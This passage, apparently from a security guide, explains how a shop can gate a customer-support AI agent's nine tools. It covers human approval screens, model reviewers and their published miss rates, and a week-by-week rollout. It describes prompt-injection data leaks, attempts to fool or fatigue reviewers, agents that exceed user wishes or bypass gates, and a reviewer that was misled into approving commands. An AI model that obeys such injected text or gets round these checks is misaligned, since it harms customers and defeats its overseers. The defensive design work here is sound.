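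Attackers can exploit reviewers' fatigue too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Someone who wanted a false payout change approved could first send the shop dozens of small, genuine requests. Limiting how many requests one customer can add to the queue would make this harder.

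### What an approver needs to see

Some bad approvals come from a lack of information. GitLab's approval card shows the tool's name and a description of the action. In 31 of the file incidents, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a request matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem. Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of request.

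| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

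When people saw more information, they approved fewer unsafe requests, but they also decided more slowly and refused a few more safe ones. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last version than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

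An approval request should therefore contain at least the effect, the resource, the amount and the destination. For a change of payout account at the shop, it might look like this:

| Field | What the finance manager sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | All future earnings of this seller go to a different bank account |
| Resource | The seller's payout record, last changed three years ago |
| Amount | $15,000 due on Friday |
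| Destination | An account ending in 4471 that the shop has never paid |
| Who asked | Someone logged in as the seller, by chat, at 10.42 today |
| Way to undo | Restore the old details before Friday |

A prompt with only the text "Allow `change_payout_account`?" would leave out everything that makes this request suspicious. The last row is there because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable.

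The gate should fill in these fields from the call and the shop's own records. If the agent wrote the summary, an attacker who controlled the agent could have it describe the change as a routine correction. Leaving out the agent's recommendation, or showing it last, also helps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research finding that people agree with a system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. As with payments, the approval must cover only the values on the screen.

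When the approver refuses, the agent needs to know how far the refusal extends. *Let the Agent Do It?* distinguishes forbidding one action from forbidding a whole approach. "Don't use this tool to change the account" leaves the agent free to try the administration website. "Don't change this account by any means" rules out the website too, so the gates on the other tools have to enforce it.

### How model reviewers work and how often they err

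Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code skips reads and edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those edits in the project's version history. Every other call goes to a fast first check that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second check then reasons through the calls that the first one flagged. Adding the second check cuts the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, and running it only on flagged calls keeps most of the speed.

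The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and hidden instructions on a web page don't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether that number came from a search or the agent made it up.

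All the error rates below come from the companies that built the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Harmless calls stopped | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of 10,000 calls from Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
| Codex Auto-review | About 0.9% of calls that users had approved | 9.7% of artificial cases of excessive initiative; 0.7% of artificial prompt injections |
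| Cursor Auto-review | Not published | Not published |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. But it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

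OpenAI's figures are from Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The 0.9% depends on the users' approvals being correct, though some users may have approved a bad call without reading it. The 0.7% covers attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team included destructive deletions and tampering, the share missed rose to 9.8%, mostly because the reviewer classified those cases as not serious enough to stop.

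Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it sees and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They built its test set from 6,122 labelled cases, drawn from roughly 12 hours of their own developers' sessions, and added artificial dangerous cases. The block and interruption rates measure how often the reviewer interrupts work, but judging how much it protects would also require a miss rate, which they don't report.

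All three reviewers work on coding agents, whose users are usually developers entitled to give them orders, so a reviewer can reasonably check whether the user wanted the action. The shop's user is a customer, who may be a thief, and a reviewer that checks only whether the user wanted the action would let a thief's refund through. The shop's reviewer would need the refund policy and the order's history, and the shop would have to measure the reviewer's error rates itself.

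### Ten harmful calls among 10,000

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of them harmful. A reviewer that catches 85% of harmful calls and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones would stop about 100 harmless calls and eight or nine harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8.5 | 99.9 | 108.4 |
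| Allowed | 1.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,891.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The reviewer stops about 108 calls, eight or nine of them harmful. So more than nine in ten of its stops are mistakes, even though it judges 99% of all calls correctly. Catching 95% of harmful calls would barely change this, since it would add only one correct stop. Cutting the rate of wrong stops to 0.4%, Anthropic's figure, would reduce total stops to about 48, and roughly one in six would be harmful calls.

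A false alarm does little harm if the agent can find another way to do the task, as OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions by its own staff's coding agents shows. The agents' isolated environment permitted 9,280 of the actions, and the reviewer judged the other 720. It rejected seven, after which the agent continued more safely in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A false alarm does more harm when it blocks a genuine refund claim, because the customer has no other way to get the money.

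If the shop gates every write, a reviewer can reduce the number a supervisor has to check. By the invented figures, about 34 of the 16,590 monthly writes are harmful. The reviewer in the example would stop 29 of those and 166 harmless ones, so a supervisor would see six or seven calls a day instead of more than 500. Nearly half of those calls would be internal notes, though, and checking the notes would cost $187 a month, at $2 each, to prevent at most $27 of loss. Leaving notes out would reduce the queue to about three calls a day.

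The queue only helps if the person reviewing it rejects the calls that shouldn't run. In one group in Yan's study, a model reviewer stopped all seven of the agent's excessive actions and passed them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Sending stopped calls to a person can therefore let through some that the reviewer was right to stop. For the most damaging calls, it may be better to refuse outright and have the customer contact staff.

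### Effects that must never happen

A model reviewer that misses 15% of harmful calls shouldn't be the only safeguard against a disaster. If it alone checked role changes, payout changes and deletions, $1,380 of their $9,200 expected monthly loss would remain. A person who stops 80% of harmful calls would leave $1,840. If both checked every call and their mistakes were unrelated, only $276 would remain. Their mistakes would probably overlap, though, because a convincing lie can fool both.

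For some effects, even a few misses are too many. If an outsider must never become an administrator, the shop needs a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as a ceiling on what the agent's credential can grant. A reviewer can then look for bad grants below that ceiling, where the shop can survive a miss.

An average error rate also doesn't capture some ways of getting around a reviewer. Wang and colleagues point out that text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the model guarding it. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also checks only actions that need permission to reach outside the agent's isolated environment, so it can't catch harm done inside that environment.

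Anthropic has added "hard denies", categories of action that its reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. This addresses the most common mistake, which was inferring consent that hadn't been given. But the reviewer still has to recognise that a call belongs to one of these categories, while a network rule can block unknown destinations without that judgement. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

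A reviewer can allow for circumstances that a fixed limit can't. That is a good reason to use a reviewer where circumstances matter and a mistake would be tolerable, as with the wording of an email.

### A response for each of the nine tools

| Tool | Main response | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| `search_help_articles` | Allow and log | Nothing, since the articles are public |
| `get_customer_record` | Fixed rule: only the logged-in customer's record | Limits on where the session can send data |
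| `add_internal_note` | Allow and log | Software treats the note as untrusted when the agent reads it again |
| `update_address` | Fixed rule: only the logged-in customer's address | A saved copy of the old address |
| `send_customer_email` | Fixed rule on the address and a model reviewer for the text | A person, if the address isn't on file |
| `issue_refund` | Fixed rule on the order, card and total | A person for large refunds |
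| `change_payout_account` | Ask a person, who confirms it with the seller | A delay before the first payment |
| `grant_role` | Withhold: the agent can only file a request for an administrator | A ceiling on the role and an end date |
| `delete_customer_record` | Ask a person | A row limit and delayed deletion |

Only `send_customer_email` gets a model reviewer, because the harm can be in the text, which contains little that a fixed rule can check. If each review costs two cents, checking 6,000 emails costs $120 a month. Emails have an expected loss of $900 a month, so the reviewer pays for itself if it prevents about a seventh of that loss. At a 1% rate of wrong stops, it would return about 60 harmless emails a month to the agent for rewriting, which takes a few seconds each.

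People at the shop would see about 390 requests a month, not counting large refunds. If 5% of all emails go to addresses that aren't on file, as assumed earlier, those emails would account for 300 of the requests, and payout changes, deletions and role requests would make up the other 90. If all the requests went into a single queue, the approver would soon learn that held calls are nearly always harmless emails, and might approve a false payout change out of habit. The shop can avoid this by sending each request to the tool's owner. The finance manager would then see one or two payout changes a day, and the support manager would see the emails.

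## Putting the checks into service in order

The shop now has a check in mind for each of its nine tools, but its engineers can't build them all in one week. A badly written rule could also turn away hundreds of honest customers on its first day. The shop therefore has to decide which checks to switch on first and how much testing each one needs.

### What the published advice says about order

OpenAI has published two different orders for introducing checks. In its 2025 practical guide, it tells product teams to start with data privacy and content safety, add guardrails as real failures turn up, and then adjust them to suit users as well as security. Its August 2026 checklist for heads of security starts with an inventory, followed by a ranking of deployments by potential impact. Then, before an agent gets more reach, the organisation must write down how the agent could fail and which actions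 need approval.

Adding guardrails after failures makes sense except for rare, costly actions. With `grant_role`, the shop would lose $50,000 before it added one. For high-risk actions, the 2025 guide separately requires human oversight until confidence in the agent grows.

Rittenhouse and Johnson's guidance for AWS and SANS advises companies to start with the highest-risk agents. According to Help Net Security, companies should record what those agents do for at least 30 days before tuning detection rules, because the rules identify unusual behaviour by comparison with normal behaviour. Default-deny requires no such record and works from the first day. AWS's security framework follows a similar order, introducing agent identities and fine-grained access on day one and adding threat detection when a prototype moves into production.

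Governments seem to recommend the opposite. In May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA and five partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance (CISA, 2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes its advice to begin with "clearly defined low-risk tasks". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly suggests starting with trained users, approved MCP servers and lower-risk internal systems.

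Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced coding agents in stages. It first gave them only to its own staff, only for low-risk systems, and without MCP servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a way to connect to approved servers. It is now extending the agents to other government agencies and plans to include contractors after that.

The two kinds of advice are compatible because the governments describe what an agent should do first, while OpenAI and AWS describe what to protect first. The shop can start with the harmless tools when giving the agent more freedom, and with the dangerous ones when adding gates.

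In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, asked industry how to secure AI agents, according to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*. Its request for information doesn't set an order for putting checks into service.

All of this is professional judgement, and OpenAI gives no measurements to support either order. AWS sells threat detection and sponsored its own session at the SANS Institute event on the subject. The advice in a Microsoft-sponsored session at the same event was to govern the data agents can reach before governing what they generate, which supports protecting sensitive reads early.

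### What developers do in practice

Developers often set priorities by what their product needs. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users and work on different teams. Each developer ranked five risks and described how their team had dealt with one of them. When explaining their rankings, developers mentioned the quality of the agent's work (14 developers), whether people would use it (13), failures in live use (12) and legal compliance (11).

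| Control the developers described | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Fixed steps or answers in place of free choice | 15 |
| Checking that the agent's actions and results are correct | 14 |
| Filtering the data that goes in or out | 11 |
| Limiting data and tools by permission | 9 |
| Narrower tools, or limits on how the agent uses them | 8 |
| Having a person confirm or revise actions | 7 |
| Stopping the agent after a time or budget limit | 3 |

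These counts show how many developers brought up each control, so they may understate how many use it. All 35 work for one company and had already worked on agent risks, so they are probably more careful than most.

Of the 35 developers, 22 mentioned engineering effort, the most common obstacle, and 15 described risks that they felt were partly someone else's responsibility. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, but the team that owned the tool had other priorities. Each row of the inventory therefore needs an owner who can have the tool switched off.

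Some developers gave a risk lower priority because it looked easy to fix, which can leave the best fixes undone. For example, removing `grant_role` from the shop's agent is easy and deals with the largest expected loss on the list.

### A sequence in five steps

The shop can combine the advice into this sequence:

1. Remove the tools the agent doesn't need, and refuse any tool that isn't in the inventory.
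2. Refuse the few severe actions, or hold them for a person, from the first day.
3. Run the other gates in observe-only mode, in which a gate records what it would have decided but stops nothing.
4. Start enforcing those gates in tiers, beginning with the ones that prevent the most loss.
5. Return to the tools left without a gate and check that this is still safe.

Observe-only mode shows how much trouble a gate would cause. Suppose the rule for `update_address` would have refused 40 of last month's 1,000 changes, and the support manager finds that 35 of those came from customers with two accounts. The engineers can then fix the rule before it blocks any customers. If the logs include each call's arguments, the engineers can run the rule on last month's calls and find the same problem in an afternoon.

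This mode can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, because the gate doesn't refuse anything. It also shows little about what the gate would miss, since few of the calls are harmful. The shop has to test both on a copy of its systems, with staff playing the attackers.

Some rules, such as capping a refund at the order's price, don't need a baseline, so the engineers only have to check that they wrote the rule correctly. A daily limit on refunds does need one, because it depends on what a normal day looks like.

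A gate that only observes does not protect anyone, so each observation period needs an end date. Without one, a busy team may leave the gate in observation mode for years.

### Why severe actions shouldn't wait for a baseline

In the invented figures, role changes, payout changes and deletions have an expected loss of $9,200 a month. Having a person review them prevents $7,360 of that for $180. If the shop only observed those calls for 30 days, it would save the $180 but lose $7,360 more on average.

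Waiting would also provide little information. The agent calls the three tools 90 times a month, and there is about a 55% chance that none of those calls is harmful. The rate at which a gate wrongly stops harmless calls is also hard to measure. If a gate would have stopped none of n harmless calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless calls. The agent reads that many customer records in half a day, but takes seven and a half months to make that many payout changes.

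Holding the calls produces a better record because someone has to decide on each one. After a month, the finance manager will have judged 40 payout changes that an observing gate would have logged unchecked.

The gate still needs a short test before it goes live. An engineer can ask the agent to change the bank details of an invented seller and check that the change runs only after approval. IMDA recommends this kind of test, in which staff attempt forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions work.

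IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted requests to its internal IT agent before launch. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms |
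| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | The agent, once an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, permission changes | People only |

Keeping the agent away from the third tier is the right start. The first tier is more doubtful. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, and a reviewer checks a sample of them every two weeks. But a reset sent to the wrong person could give an attacker two weeks inside an account, or longer if that request isn't in the sample. The attacks on Instagram's recovery tool show that this can happen.

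### The nine tools, week by week

The timetable below assumes the shop's engineers can build about one new gate a week. Another team would need different dates but could use similar conditions.

| Tool and check | Preparation | Enforced from | Condition for enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grant_role`: withheld | None | Week 1 | The agent can file a request but can't make the change |
| `change_payout_account`: held for a person | Test on an invented seller | Week 1 | The test change waits for the finance manager |
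| `delete_customer_record`: held for a person, with a row limit | Test on invented customers | Week 1 | The test deletion waits, and the row limit refuses a larger one |
| `get_customer_record`: own record only | Observe in week 1 | Week 2 | Someone has explained every stop the gate would have made in about 4,600 reads |
| `send_customer_email`: address rule | Observe in week 2 | Week 3 | The gate would hold about ten emails a day, and staff can answer them the same day |
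| `issue_refund`: price and card rules | Run on last month's refunds in week 3 | Week 4 | The rules refuse no honest refund |
| `update_address`: own address only | Observe in weeks 3 and 4 | Week 5 | No wrong stops in at least 300 changes, and an engineer has restored an old address |
| `send_customer_email`: model reviewer | Observe in weeks 4 and 5 | Week 6 | It stops at most 1% of harmless emails and catches most of the bad ones that staff plant |
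| `issue_refund`: daily limits | Observe in weeks 4 to 8 | Week 9 | The limits would have stopped almost no honest customers, even on the busiest day |
| `add_internal_note` and `search_help_articles`: logged | None | Not enforced | In week 12, staff check that the agent still treats notes as untrusted and that every article is still public |

The gates put into service in the first week cover 70% of the expected loss. Customer records come next because they account for the largest share of the remaining expected loss and the agent reads them often enough that a week of observation is sufficient.

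If a gate doesn't meet its condition, it stays in observation mode while the engineers correct the rule, and the other gates start being enforced. The shop could also begin by enforcing a gate in a tenth of conversations, so that a mistake in the rule affects fewer customers. But an attacker could keep opening new conversations until one was unprotected, so this stage should last only a few days.

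### Tools with no rule, and gates that fail

From the first week, the gate should refuse any tool that has no rule. GitLab documents the opposite default, under which an agent could use a tool that arrived in an update before anyone had looked at it. OpenAI recommends a registry and a gateway so that a tool can't enter production just because an agent found it. IMDA recommends refusing new actions that have no approval policy.

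Refusing a harmless tool is also an easier mistake to discover than allowing a harmful one, because a task fails and someone asks why. The shop may first hear about the harmful tool from a customer.

When an agent is already running, blocking tools that are missing from the inventory by default will break any task that needs them. The engineers can first find most of these tools in the logs and give each one a rule, even if the rule is only "allow and log". A tool that runs once a year may still be missed and blocked, so its owner needs a quick way to add it. The person whose task failed shouldn't be able to add the tool alone, because people in a hurry are likely to approve a tool without checking it.

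If the gate breaks, the safe default is to refuse every call, but the shop can make an exception for `search_help_articles`. The agent makes about 100 calls an hour, and half of them are searches of public articles. Letting those through keeps the agent useful during an outage, and an attacker who crashed the gate could reach only public pages. Reads of customer records should stop along with the writes.

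IMDA recommends refusing the action when supervisors can't be reached, so a payout change should stay blocked while the finance manager is away, unless a deputy approves it. The software should also refuse severe actions when it can't write to the log, since nobody could reconstruct them later.

When a gate is only observing, its crash shouldn't stop the calls, because it would not have blocked them anyway. The engineers still need an alert, since a gap in the record could make the gate look ready too soon.

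The shop should rehearse these failures by switching off the gate in a test copy and attempting a payout change. OpenAI also recommends drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions covered | Severe actions with a gate decision, divided by all severe actions the agent completed or attempted | Anything below 100% |
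| Wrong stops | Harmless calls the gate stopped, divided by all harmless calls | A sudden rise, or customers abandoning their requests |
| Waiting time | The median wait for a decision, and the wait for the slowest tenth | Waits longer than customers accept |
| Overrides | Held calls that a person refused or changed, divided by all held calls | A rate near zero when staff have planted bad requests |
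| Bypasses | Changes the agent made that have no gate decision | Even one |

Calls that bypass the gate don't appear in its log, so the shop has to start from the logs of the payment system, the database and the identity service. Suppose the payment system recorded 42 payout changes by the agent last month, while the gate recorded 40 approvals. Two changes bypassed the gate, perhaps through the administration website. The gate covered 95% of the changes, but the two it missed could have cost $30,000.

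This comparison works only if the agent has its own login everywhere. If it shares one with the support staff, nobody can tell which changes were the agent's. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity that belongs to a named person, department or supervising agent.

The shop shouldn't wait for a monthly report to act on a bypass. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends containing some behaviour immediately and leaving other cases to people. A payout change without an approval is clear enough for software to suspend the agent's credential at once.

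Overrides are harder to interpret. IMDA suggests that few overrides and quick decisions may mean people are approving without reading. But a careful reviewer also refuses few requests when nearly all of them are genuine, so the shop still needs planted requests. Decision times can still help. If the manager is supposed to phone each seller, an approval after ten seconds means the manager didn't phone.

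### When to loosen a gate

OpenAI's practical guide recommends human oversight until confidence in the agent grows, but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The 3/n estimate gives a rough answer. Based on the figures used to rank the tools, human review is worth its cost only while the expected loss per call is above $2.50.

| | `issue_refund` | `change_payout_account` |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per harmful call | $120 | $15,000 |
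| Review pays for itself if harm is more common than | 1 in 48 calls | 1 in 6,000 calls |
| Harmless calls in a row needed to show it is rarer | About 144 | About 18,000 |
| Time the agent takes to make that many calls | 3 days | 37 years |

A good record can justify letting the agent's ordinary refunds through without human approval, provided that someone has checked the refunds behind that record. The agent will never make enough payout changes for their record to justify skipping approval.

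The shop can loosen that gate only by reducing the loss from each mistake or adding another control. Suppose it delayed the first payment to every new account and warned the seller at the old address, and this cut the average loss to $500. It would then need about 600 harmless changes in a row, or 15 months of them, before loosening the gate. GovTech made a similar exchange with its coding agents. Its staff had too many approvals to handle, so it let users run agents in isolated environments where some commands no longer needed approval.

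OpenAI advises security teams to confirm, before giving an agent more freedom, that someone has approved the extra authority and that monitoring and recovery are still adequate. At the shop, the tool's owner makes this decision. The loosened gate should return to observe-only mode rather than be removed, so the owner can see what it would have stopped and switch it back on within minutes.

### Which changes need a new review

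IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review. Its examples are a new model, a changed tool, a shift in the business, unusual behaviour by the agent, and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for small edits to the prompt, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate risk assessment when a change affects high-stakes decisions.

A small edit to the prompt can have a large effect. If the support manager adds "offer a refund before the customer asks", refunds might double overnight, even though the model and tools haven't changed. The daily limits would then block refunds to honest customers. Any edit that mentions money, customer data or permissions therefore deserves more than a light review.

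When the shop changes models, the gates it already enforces should stay on. A rule that compares a refund with the order's price works the same way whichever model proposed the refund. The number of held calls, the rate of wrong stops and the reviewer's mistakes may change, so the engineers should run the new model on a test copy and compare its calls with the old model's. They also have to restart the count of harmless calls from zero, because the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one.
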